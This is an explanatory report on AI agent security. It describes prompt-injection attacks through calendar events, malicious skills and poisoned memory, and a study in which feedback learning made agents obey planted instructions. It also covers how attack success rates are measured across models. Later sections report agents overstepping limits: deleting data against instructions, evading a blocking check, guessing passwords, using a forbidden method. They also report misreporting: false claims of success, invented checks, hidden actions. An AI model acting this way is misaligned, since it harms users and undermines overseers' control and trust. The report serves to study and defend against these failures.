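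The agent can also keep its access after the employee has submitted the expense report, until the user disconnects the account or the service withdraws permission. OAuth lets a service issue access tokens that expire quickly, but the service can also issue a refresh token, which software uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Short lifetimes therefore protect mainly against a thief who has copied an access token. If the employee connected the mailbox in January for one expense report, a hostile email that arrives in March can still exploit that connection when the agent next reads the mail.

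### From a calendar event to the whole computer

Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that users can install on their own computers from Anthropic's marketplace with one click. They run without a sandbox, unlike the browser add-ons they resemble, and can read files, run commands and use stored credentials.

In February 2026, the browser-security company LayerX reported that a single Google Calendar event could let an attacker take over a computer that had these extensions installed. The user only had to ask Claude, in vague terms, to deal with recent events. Claude read instructions in the event and passed them to an extension that could run commands. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* reports that 50 extensions were affected. The attack did not require a malicious extension, because it used the calendar connector and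 the command tool as designed.

LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and said Anthropic had decided not to fix it. Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" (the set of attacks it undertakes to defend against) because users choose which local servers to run and what to permit. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, a spokesperson added that the victim must have deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic recommends the same caution as with any third-party software.

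Anthropic is right that the attack depends on these choices, so the maximum score looks too high. But the comparison with other software is weak. Anyone who installs an ordinary program has to trust its developer. Here, the user could trust the developers of both tools and still lose control of the computer to whoever wrote the calendar event. By allowing commands to run without approval, the user had in effect given that permission to anyone whose text Claude might read, which few people would expect from connecting a calendar.

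### Skills that are malicious from the start

A skill is often little more than a text file of instructions for the agent. An agent is supposed to follow its skills, whereas obeying a stranger's email is a mistake, so a malicious skill can work without a software bug. The skill also gets the agent's permissions, which may include running commands, reading files and sending messages.

Snyk's *How a Malicious Google Skill on ClawHub Tricks Users Into Installing Malware* (2026) describes a skill from ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. A user who wanted the agent to check Gmail could end up with this skill, which supposedly required an extra program. The agent told the user to install the program, which was malware, and the user did.

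Snyk, a company that sells security software, also scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skills.sh. Snyk (2026) published these results on February 5:

| What Snyk found | Skills | Share of those scanned |
|---|---|---|
| At least one security flaw of any kind | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| At least one critical flaw | 534 | 13.4% |
| Malicious content, confirmed by human reviewers | 76 | 1.9% |

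In its headline, Snyk calls the 1,467 skills "malicious payloads", which is wrong by its own figures. Many were carelessly written, for example with passwords or access keys left in them. Others read outside web pages, which is often a skill's purpose but also exposes the agent to prompt injection.

The count of 76 confirmed cases is more reliable but incomplete, because people reviewed only some of the skills. A single account was responsible for more than 40 skills built on the same pattern, so the cases don't represent 76 separate attackers.

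Other companies reported different numbers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Koi Security's finding of 341 malicious skills and Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills it analyzed were malicious. These figures can't be compared directly because the companies examined different sets of skills. They also don't show how many people installed a malicious skill or lost anything through it.

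According to Snyk, publishing a skill on ClawHub had required only a text file and a week-old account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and nobody reviewed the skill for security. After the February reports, ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and a tool called ClawScan. It also began blocking downloads of skills flagged as malicious. In June it announced that NVIDIA would help with the screening.

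Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May, after the first reports, and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them installed programs that steal information from Macs. Another hid its malware in a file too large for many scanners to process. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them.

The other two skills are harder for malware scanners to catch, because they did harm through the agent's ordinary actions. One offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges, but directed the agent to recommend products through links that earned the skill's publisher a commission. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet, in a scheme to profit from the launch of a new token.

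The financial adviser also downloaded its list of products from the publisher's server each time it ran, so the publisher could change the recommendations after ClawHub had checked the skill and the user had installed it. Snyk found that 2.9% of skills on ClawHub depended on outside content that could change their behavior after they were checked.

Removing a malicious skill may not undo the damage. Some early malicious skills scheduled a task that kept the computer in contact with the attackers after the user had deleted the skill. Snyk also advises OpenClaw users to check the agent's memory files, since a skill can change those.

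### Instructions that stay in memory

Without memory, a planted instruction usually loses its effect when the conversation ends. Many agent products now save facts and preferences and add them to the context of later conversations. If the agent also saves an attacker's instruction, it will read that instruction again during unrelated tasks.

Zvika Babo of the security company Radware demonstrated a group of attacks on ChatGPT, described in Radware's *ZombieAgent*. The simplest began with a malicious email. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, it read the email and sent private data to the attacker without the user noticing. The same approach could reach other connected services, such as Google Drive and Outlook, as well as the user's chat history. One version also collected addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could send the malicious email to more people.

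The attack on memory required the user to share a malicious file with ChatGPT only once. ChatGPT saved the attacker's instructions and followed them before answering each new message, even in new chats. OpenAI had restricted the use of memory and connectors in the same chat, but Babo found a gap in the restriction. Radware also showed that an attacker could change a medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice.

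Babo reported the flaws on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on December 16. Radware published its findings in January, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that the fix stops ChatGPT from opening a link from an email unless the link is in a public index or the user provided it directly.

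According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), a web address itself is unlikely to carry anything private if a crawler with no access to users' conversations has already found that exact address on the public web. ChatGPT can therefore open such addresses automatically. For any other address, it looks for a different website or shows the user a warning. OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted websites because many trusted sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, and because frequent warnings teach people to click through without reading.

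OpenAI applies a similar idea to apps inside ChatGPT. The apps run in a sandbox that can detect unexpected communications and ask for the user's consent, according to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*.

The link check blocks one way of sending out stolen data, but OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't make a page's content trustworthy. It also can't, by itself, keep a bad instruction out of ChatGPT's memory. The false medical history would be harmful even if no data left the user's account.

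### Agents that learn the wrong lesson

An agent that learns from its user can become easier to attack even if no attacker has touched its memory. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) found this by testing OpenClaw with two experimental add-ons that let it learn from feedback. One add-on has a second model write reusable skills after each conversation. The other uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself so that it repeats behavior that earned a good response.

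In the training phase, a simulated user asked the agent to read a file or message and complete the task described in it. The user thanked the agent when it did so and corrected it when it didn't. In the test phase, the agent received new documents containing similar instructions from an outsider, but the user asked only for a report or summary. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the outsider's instruction. A program checked whether the action had happened, for example whether a new file existed or a new member had joined a chat channel.

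The researchers used five tasks involving files, email and Slack, with 40 new documents for each. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded before and after learning.

| Model | With learned skills | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% → 53.5% | 7.2% → 46.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.0% → 38.5% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% → 19.2% | 1.2% → 18.5% |
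| Inkling-Small | 2.2% → 16.2% | 3.0% → 6.0% |

With learned skills, attacks became more successful in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task after only twelve training conversations. With reinforcement learning, attacks became more successful in 8 of 15 combinations.

A user might see only an improvement. After learning, GPT-OSS-20B delivered the requested summary in one email task 98% of the time, up from 44%. But it also added someone to a chat channel without permission in 63% of cases, which it had never done before learning.

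The agents had learned to carry out tasks they found in documents, but not that they should do so only when the user asked. Further experiments with Qwen3.8-27B support this explanation. On one task, learning had raised the success rate of attacks from 0% to 36%. Adding an equal number of conversations in which the agent just read harmless documents made almost no difference. When those documents also contained tasks, and the user praised the agent for not carrying them out, the rate fell to 6%.

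Wang and colleagues also tried a standard defense, which puts markers around everything a tool returns and tells the model to act on it only with the user's authorization. In one test, attacks that had never worked before the agents were trained succeeded at least 95% of the time afterward. The defense reduced that rate to 38% for agents trained with reinforcement learning and 48% for agents with learned skills.

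The experiment was short and used simulated services and fairly small models, so it doesn't show how much resistance a commercial agent would lose over months of use. In the main experiment, the user also approved every task the agent found in a document, which made the training one-sided. Real users sometimes want such tasks left alone, but they may never tell the agent, because someone who asks for a summary and gets one has no reason to praise the agent for ignoring the tasks in the document.

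## How often do attacks succeed, and how is that measured?

The same AI model can resist every prompt injection in one test and be easy to hijack in another. In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, according to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts in a coding test failed, but when the model operated a computer through the screen, attackers who had 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Newer models resist far better, and Anthropic has since reported a success rate of zero for attacks on Opus 5 in a browser. That result covers one set of attacks and one set of safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new kind of attack.

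### What the rate counts

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. Testers build scenarios, each with a task from the user, content for the agent to read, and a harmful result that the attacker wants. In the expense-report example, the content might be a hostile email, and the attacker might want the agent to send a salary letter to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the letter. An agent that tries to obey the attacker but attaches the wrong file is usually counted as resisting, so a more capable agent can have a higher attack success rate without being easier to fool.

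Testers can also report the same results in several ways. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 14 scenarios in which it used a computer through the screen, with 200 attack attempts in each. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.54%. All of them were in the same scenario, so attacks succeeded in 1 of the 14 scenarios, or 7%, and about 7.5% of the attempts in that scenario worked. A reader who sees only the 0.54% figure would think the agent much safer than a reader who sees only the 7% figure.

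A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent refuses too much. An agent that refuses to do anything after reading an email can't be hijacked by email, but it also can't do legitimate tasks afterward, such as filing an expense report. Testers therefore need to measure how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes with the same safeguards on. Anthropic's tables of attack results for Opus 5 don't include that figure.

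### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, show where this formula goes wrong. Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems, found that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The table compares Gray Swan's measurements with the formula's predictions.

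| Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The prediction is close for ten attempts but much too high for a hundred, because the formula treats every case as equally easy to attack. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the other 37%. The average success rate for one attempt is still 4.7%, but it rises to 34% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured.

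Other mixtures would fit these three figures too. Some of the remaining 37% may be very hard to attack rather than impossible, in which case the rate would keep rising slowly after the hundredth attempt. Either way, the model was much weaker in some cases than in others, so a user can't tell much about a particular task from an average. The rate for a single attempt also depends heavily on the cases that are easiest to attack. A company can lower it a great deal by fixing those, while an attacker who keeps trying can still succeed in other cases.

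The formula can also predict too little, because attackers learn from their failures.

Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 63% of cases after a hundred attempts, a lower rate than for its rivals. The Decoder reports rates as high as 92% for models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Anthropic's figure of about 1% for Opus 4.5 came from its own browser test, which used different attacks, settings and safeguards.

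### The same model in different settings

Anthropic's July tests covered coding, use of the screen, and browsing. The table gives the results with "thinking" on, meaning the model reasons in writing before it acts. The safeguards were programs that check what the agent reads for planted instructions. In the browser tests, they also included a program that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic calls this combination auto mode.

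| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% of attempts; 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Screen | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 came out two months after Opus 4.8, and attack attempts against it succeeded about a tenth as often. The improvement appears without any safeguards, so it comes from the model itself.

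The successes were again concentrated in a few scenarios. In the browser, Opus 5 resisted every attempt in 118 of 129 scenarios, but about 43% of attempts in the other 11 succeeded. If the overall success rate of 3.70% had applied equally to every scenario, attackers making ten attempts at each would have succeeded at least once in about 40 of them.

A model's resistance to attacks in one setting doesn't reliably predict its resistance in another. Attacks on Mythos 5, at the time a more capable model overall than Opus 5, succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding and 0.82% on the screen, but 29.7% in the browser. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate in the browser without safeguards, at 0.93%, but a higher rate than Opus 5 on the screen. Thinking made Opus 4.8 safer in coding but less safe in the browser. Without thinking, the rates were 17.44% in coding and 17.8% in the browser.

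Newer models also don't always resist attacks better than older ones. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's May report on Opus 4.8, gave the success rate for browser attacks without safeguards as 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, which was not yet on sale. Mythos 5 came later and did much worse than Mythos Preview, if the May and July reports used the same test. They probably did, because both give 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

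With safeguards, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser was 0.5% in the May report and 0.08% in the July report, where one attempt out of 1,290 succeeded. The July figure is for auto mode, which Anthropic describes as its strongest set of safeguards. The protections may therefore have improved between the two tests, or Anthropic may have chosen a stronger configuration to report.

Safeguards have helped less when the agent works through the screen. For Opus 4.6, they reduced the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in the July test, so the difference may have come from just three scenarios. For Opus 4.8, safeguards lowered the share of successful attempts from 7.14% to 5.11%, but attackers succeeded at least once in eight scenarios with safeguards and seven without.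 With so few scenarios, a difference of one may be chance.

### How the companies' models compare

Comparisons between companies are rare because each company chooses its own tests. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April report on GPT-5.5 has one section on prompt injection, which covers known attacks through connectors. The report gives a robustness score, where higher is better, while Anthropic gives an attack success rate, where lower is better. Even after converting one scale to the other, a result for known attacks through connectors can't be compared with a result for new attacks in a browser.

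A shared benchmark from Gray Swan avoids some of these problems. Gray Swan built it with Anthropic and other AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a competition in early 2026, participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios that involved stealing private data, destroying data, taking over a system, or making unwanted payments. The organizers kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic reported these results in July:

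| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Any such safeguards would favor the other companies, so this difference can't explain Anthropic's lead. However, Anthropic helped build the benchmark and published the comparison. It also notes that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because participants attacked that model during the competition.

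A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in the comparison, succeeded 3.1% of the time. That is higher than the success rate for fifteen attempts against Anthropic's Opus 5. If every case had been equally vulnerable, at least one of fifteen attempts against Sol would have succeeded 38% of the time, nearly twice the measured rate. Sol, like Opus 5, seems to have had a limited number of weak spots that attackers could hit repeatedly.

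The gap between Sol and Luna matters to users because companies often send simpler tasks to smaller models to save money, as OpenAI does with Dots. The user may not know which model is reading a given email. Smaller models aren't always less resistant to attacks, though. Sonnet 5 had the best browser result without safeguards, and *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

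These results are also for models, not products. Meta has put other controls around the Muse agent, so Muse Spark's 16.5% doesn't measure how often an attack on the agent would work. OpenAI has replaced all the GPT models in the table, so none of their results reflect how its current products perform.

### Attackers who adapt

The Gray Swan benchmark is a fixed collection of attacks that were found months before Opus 5 came out. A low score shows that a model resists attacks that worked on earlier models. Anthropic warns that such collections can give "a false sense of security", because a model may still be vulnerable to a new kind of attack. Anthropic has also stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark, on which its models had scored at or near the best possible score for several releases.

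*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, describes how researchers broke 12 published defenses. The attack success rates reported in the original tests were near zero for most of the defenses. When the researchers designed attacks for each defense, those attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original figures may have been accurate for the attacks tested, but they did not show how the defenses would perform against attacks designed to break them.

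The July coding and screen tests instead use Shade, an adaptive tool from Gray Swan that changes its attacks after seeing how the model responds. Shade combines automated search and training with ideas from human testers. For the screen tests, Shade developed its attacks directly on the test scenarios. For the coding tests, it developed them on the same scenarios but against older models, and Anthropic then used those attacks on the new ones. The coding figures may therefore understate what an attacker could do after practicing on Opus 5 itself.

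Professional testers wrote the browser attacks. Anthropic never used the 129 test environments in training, so Opus 5 couldn't have memorized them. Anthropic also chose environments in which the agent always encountered the attack, so a model couldn't get a good score just by never opening the page containing it.

In the coding tests, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in February. By July, attackers were succeeding in 7% to 17% of attempts against Opus 4.8, a newer model from the same line. Opus 4.8 may have been easier to attack, or Anthropic may have used a stronger attacker or harder scenarios. Either way, the February result was not a reliable guide to how safe Anthropic's programming agents would be over the next few months.

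Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real life in some ways, because real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. This is a good argument for a company that runs its own agent with private instructions and unusual connectors, but a weaker one for products like Cowork and Muse. Anyone can open an account with those products and practice where no victim will notice the failures, so an attacker may have made a thousand attempts before sending a real user the first email.

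Anthropic used to supplement these tests with a bug bounty in which outsiders attacked its latest model directly. It was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it released the model, so the July report had no results from outsiders who were free to choose their own methods.

### Does a result near zero carry over to the product?

The browser result for Opus 5 is the strongest reason for optimism. The Decoder covered it in an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The test ran the model inside Cowork, a product people can buy, and with auto mode on, Opus 5 followed none of the attacks, with or without thinking.

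But a perfect score on 129 scenarios doesn't rule out failures. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that agents face, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The real uncertainty is larger because testers wrote the scenarios and future attackers will write different ones.

The 0% rate also depends on auto mode being on. According to Anthropic, Cowork always checks what the agent reads for planted instructions, even with auto mode off. The company left this check out of the "no safeguards" test to show how the model behaves by itself. Someone who uses Cowork without auto mode therefore has more protection than in the "no safeguards" test but less than in the test with auto mode. The attack success rate for that person is presumably between 0% and 3.70%, but the table doesn't give it.

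SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), an AI-written summary of a post by Willison, is less reassuring about auto mode. It reports an attack on Anthropic's programming agent that worked 80% of the time. That figure measures how reliably one attack works once someone has found it, and a criminal would choose an attack like this one. The browser figure averages many attacks, most of which fail, so the two results don't contradict each other.

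Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model, released in September, as more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessor, Opus 5. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 tied for the lowest attack success rate of any model in Gray Swan's test, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026). Anthropic's system card reports that Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 in every prompt-injection test.

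According to the same system card, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own messages. Anthropic's tests didn't cover this weakness because they put the hostile text in something the agent retrieves, such as a web page or a file, where a label marks it as coming from a tool. Pasted text is part of the user's message, so the model can only use the wording to work out which part is the request. Digital Matters found no figure for the size of this problem.

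An office worker who pastes a supplier's email into the chat for a summary, instead of connecting the whole mailbox, keeps the other emails private. But if the agent also has access to files or a browser, the pasted email could do more harm with Opus 5.5 than if the agent had opened it through a connector.

Some attacks on released products would not show up in these rates. When NebuSec's researchers took over a Muse user's virtual machine, they relied on flaws in the browser and the operating system, which a test of the model's judgment can't detect. The tests also use an agent as its maker supplies it, before its user's praise, plug-ins and saved memories have changed it.

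A program that checks whether an attack succeeded looks for a definite event, such as a deleted file or a completed payment, so it would miss shopping advice that a seller had slanted.

One reason to expect much lower rates in everyday use is that every test task includes an attack, while most real emails and web pages contain none. The chance that a task ends in a successful attack is the chance that the agent encounters an attack multiplied by the chance that it then obeys. If one task in 10,000 involved a hostile page and 3.70% of the attacks worked, about one task in 270,000 would end in a successful attack. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented for illustration. The real figure depends on how many criminals use the method and whom they target, which attack success rates don't measure. A journalist or a company's finance director may face far more attacks than the average user, and better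 ones.

Published attack success rates are most useful for comparing models in the same test. They are a good reason to choose Opus 5 over Opus 4.8 for browsing, and to turn on auto mode. They are much weaker evidence that either agent can safely read strangers' emails while it can also send out confidential files, because an attacker needs to find only one scenario like the 11 in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded almost half the time.

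## What can go wrong when nobody is attacking?

An agent can harm its user even when nobody is attacking. It may misunderstand the task, do more than the user asked, destroy or alter data, or misstate what it did. In the expense-report example, the agent might claim for the wrong trip, file a claim that nobody requested, save cropped copies over the original photographs, or write that the report includes every receipt when it skipped one.

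A single incident can combine several of these failures. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit. By his own public account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. It deleted the application's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies, and then wrote that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin might have given up on the records if he had believed this, but he tried the restore function himself and it worked. He lost time and some confidence in the product.

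Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones.

### Misunderstanding the task

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, let Meta's AI agent, Muse, handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which is based on reporting by the Guardian, describes how a buyer named Usman asked about a keyboard Robb was selling, and Muse agreed on a price and sent him Robb's address in Toronto. Usman thought throughout that he was writing to Robb. When he arrived with his wife and daughter and texted that he was there, Muse replied, "yep I'm here!" Robb wasn't at home and didn't know that anyone was coming. Usman left after 20 minutes, and an hour later he received an apology that said the seller had been "tied up".

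Robb said he had entered his address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to give it to buyers, and that Muse had accepted low offers without asking him. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Meta began an investigation and that it was at first unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had. *Muse AI Meta Bagikan Alamat Rumah Pengguna, Ini yang Terjadi* (Jumali, 2026) traces the case to a misreading of the permission settings.

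Entering a pickup address looks like permission to share it, since the address is useless unless a buyer eventually receives it. But most sellers would want to know who was coming and when. A human assistant would probably have checked that Robb would be home, without needing a rule to do so.

Muse later wrote, "I never asked for consent," but this is weak evidence about the cause. When a user asks a model to explain an earlier action, the model writes a plausible account from the text in its context. That account may be wrong about which permissions the model had or why it acted.

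An agent can also misunderstand a task by guessing when it should ask. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the training of Opus 5 and found cases in which the model decided that a problem contained a typo and reinterpreted it without saying so. In other cases it made up missing information instead of pointing out the gap. Suppose one of the taxi receipts has a date outside the trip. The agent might treat this as a printing error and change the date in the report, when the receipt is actually for a private journey. The total would then be wrong, and nothing in the finished report would show that the agent had guessed.

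### Doing more than the user asked

During training, Opus 5 often did work that the user hadn't requested, especially on programming tasks, where it added repairs, tests and new files. In one session, the user asked it only to explain how a feature worked. While preparing the explanation, the model noticed a mistake in its earlier work. It acknowledged in its written reasoning that the user had asked for "explanation, not changes", but it fixed the mistake anyway, added six tests, and then offered to undo everything.

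Many users would be grateful for that repair. In every training episode that Anthropic's reviewers read in full, the model disclosed what it had added, though sometimes only in part. The same behavior is more dangerous in a mailbox. An agent looking for a hotel bill may notice an unanswered complaint and try to fix the problem by replying, and a sent email can't be undone the way a code change can.

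Agents can also go beyond their task when they meet an obstacle. An employee who finds a door locked knows they may not be allowed in, but an agent working toward a goal can mistake a refused request for an ordinary technical problem, such as a misspelled file name, and try another route. Such persistence usually makes an agent useful, but the agent has to work out from context which obstacles are faults and which are limits that someone set on purpose.

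Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Opus 5, and of some test runs, found several cases in which the model got this wrong:

- A check on proposed code changes wrongly blocked an early version of the model. The model worked out what was triggering the check and found a way around it, instead of reporting the error.
- Another early version was accidentally logged out of a service during a test. It tried common passwords, then found another way in that someone had left open.
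- A nearly finished version had instructions not to fetch web pages by running commands. When the permitted tool failed, its reasoning quoted the rule, argued that a strict reading would be absurd, and fetched the page by the forbidden method. It didn't tell the user.

According to Anthropic, the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases, not pursuing a goal of its own. That is somewhat reassuring, but the owner of the account with the guessed password would have the same problem either way. In the second case, the model had been using the service legitimately until it met an accidental obstacle, which shows how a small fault can turn permitted work into something close to a break-in. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have also reported that agents left their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

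### Destroying or altering data

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how the AI agent OpenClaw began deleting email from her inbox. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked well on a small test mailbox. When it started deleting messages from her real one, she told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going until she ran to the computer it was working on.

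According to Yue, her real mailbox was so large that it filled the agent's context. OpenClaw then replaced the earlier conversation with a shorter version, as Codex does, but the shorter version left out her instruction to wait for approval. The agent still had the goal of clearing the inbox and the access to do it.

A prohibition may be especially easy to lose this way. The agent can find out which steps it has completed by checking for moved messages or new files, but an instruction to wait is recorded only in the conversation. Yue's test on the small mailbox couldn't have revealed the problem because it never filled the context.

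An agent can also delete data in violation of a rule that is still in its context. Anthropic ran Opus 5 through about 3,200 simulated sessions in which another model tried to provoke bad behavior. In one, the user asked the agent to "clean up the batch". A reminder then appeared that any deletion needed the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn and that earlier approvals didn't carry over. In its reasoning, the model noted that the user's request had come in the previous turn, but it treated the request as authorization anyway and deleted all 120 jobs in the batch.

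Yue's agent had lost the rule, while Opus 5 still had it but reasoned that it didn't apply. Better memory would help only with the first problem. The second requires a safeguard that works whatever the model decides, such as software that refuses to delete anything until the user presses a button.

Asking an agent to "clean up", "tidy" or "organize" files is risky without specifying what it may delete. The user may want the files sorted into labeled folders, but the agent may delete any that look like duplicates.

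Alterations can be worse than deletions, which are easier to notice and which a backup can often reverse. If an agent changes a supplier's bank details in one row of a spreadsheet, or overwrites a signed contract with an edited draft, the file still opens normally. By the time someone notices, every recent backup may contain the altered version.

### Reporting work that didn't happen

Anthropic's records for Opus 5 help explain why agents so often claim success after failing, as they did in *AutomationBench*.

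In one test, the model had to calculate a company's net working capital, a measure of its short-term funds, and choose from a list of answers. It subtracted 2,400 from 5,700 and got 3,300, which wasn't on the list. It guessed that the expected answer was 3,600 and presented that figure as the result of the subtraction. Its reasoning shows that it left the 2,400 out of the final message because a reader who saw it could have noticed that the subtraction was wrong.

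The model writes its final message after doing the work, and nothing forces the message to match what it did. Training may even reward a mismatch, because a grader that checks only the final answer gives a confident guess that happens to be right as much credit as a careful calculation. In the training episodes, Opus 5 sometimes claimed to have run checks that don't appear in its reasoning. It also occasionally invented the output of programs it hadn't run, or blamed a visible defect on its environment and declared the task finished.

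Some false reports are closer to carelessness. An agent may hand parts of a job to subordinate agents and pass on their claims without checking them. The user then reads a second-hand summary, in which "probably done" may have become "done". Another Anthropic model, which reviewed a draft of the Opus 5 assessment, noted signs of agents passing on unchecked claims in the company's internal reports.

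False reports make the other three failures worse. Lemkin recovered his database because he tested the agent's claim that recovery was impossible. A user who believes a false report of success has no reason to look for the missing work, and may discover the problem only when a customer complains.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex in October, and expected it to do more complex tasks with less human help.

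OpenAI's cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorized, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) adds that the model continued with tasks when it should have asked for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it also sometimes hid what it had or hadn't done.

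Overstepping is worse when the agent also conceals it, because the user doesn't know what to correct. A user can cope with an agent that oversteps if it reports every extra step, as Opus 5 mostly did in its programming sessions.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI tests for these failures and will give up a planned release because of them. It is also evidence that progress can reverse. On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Less than four weeks later, the next version was worse at this, even though OpenAI expected it to be more capable. Users therefore can't assume that an updated agent will be at least as careful as the version they trust.

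### What the makers' figures count

Makers publish some figures on these failures, but the figures count different things.

| Finding | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of cases | Model outputs, in Anthropic's internal use and some tests, in which monitoring found such an attempt | How often it happens in customers' tasks |
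| Opus 5 gave a seriously misleading account of how it reached an answer in fewer than 0.01% of cases | Outputs from the same monitoring, at least as serious as the working-capital example | Milder cases, and ones the monitoring missed |
| Opus 5 was less reckless with tools than Opus 4.8, but ignored explicit limits about as often | Scores that a judge model gave to simulated sessions, many designed to provoke bad behavior | How often either happens in normal use |
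| GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol | Flags in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal Codex tasks | How much harm the flagged actions would have done |
| GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor | Results on two internal evaluations | How often users would have met the problem |

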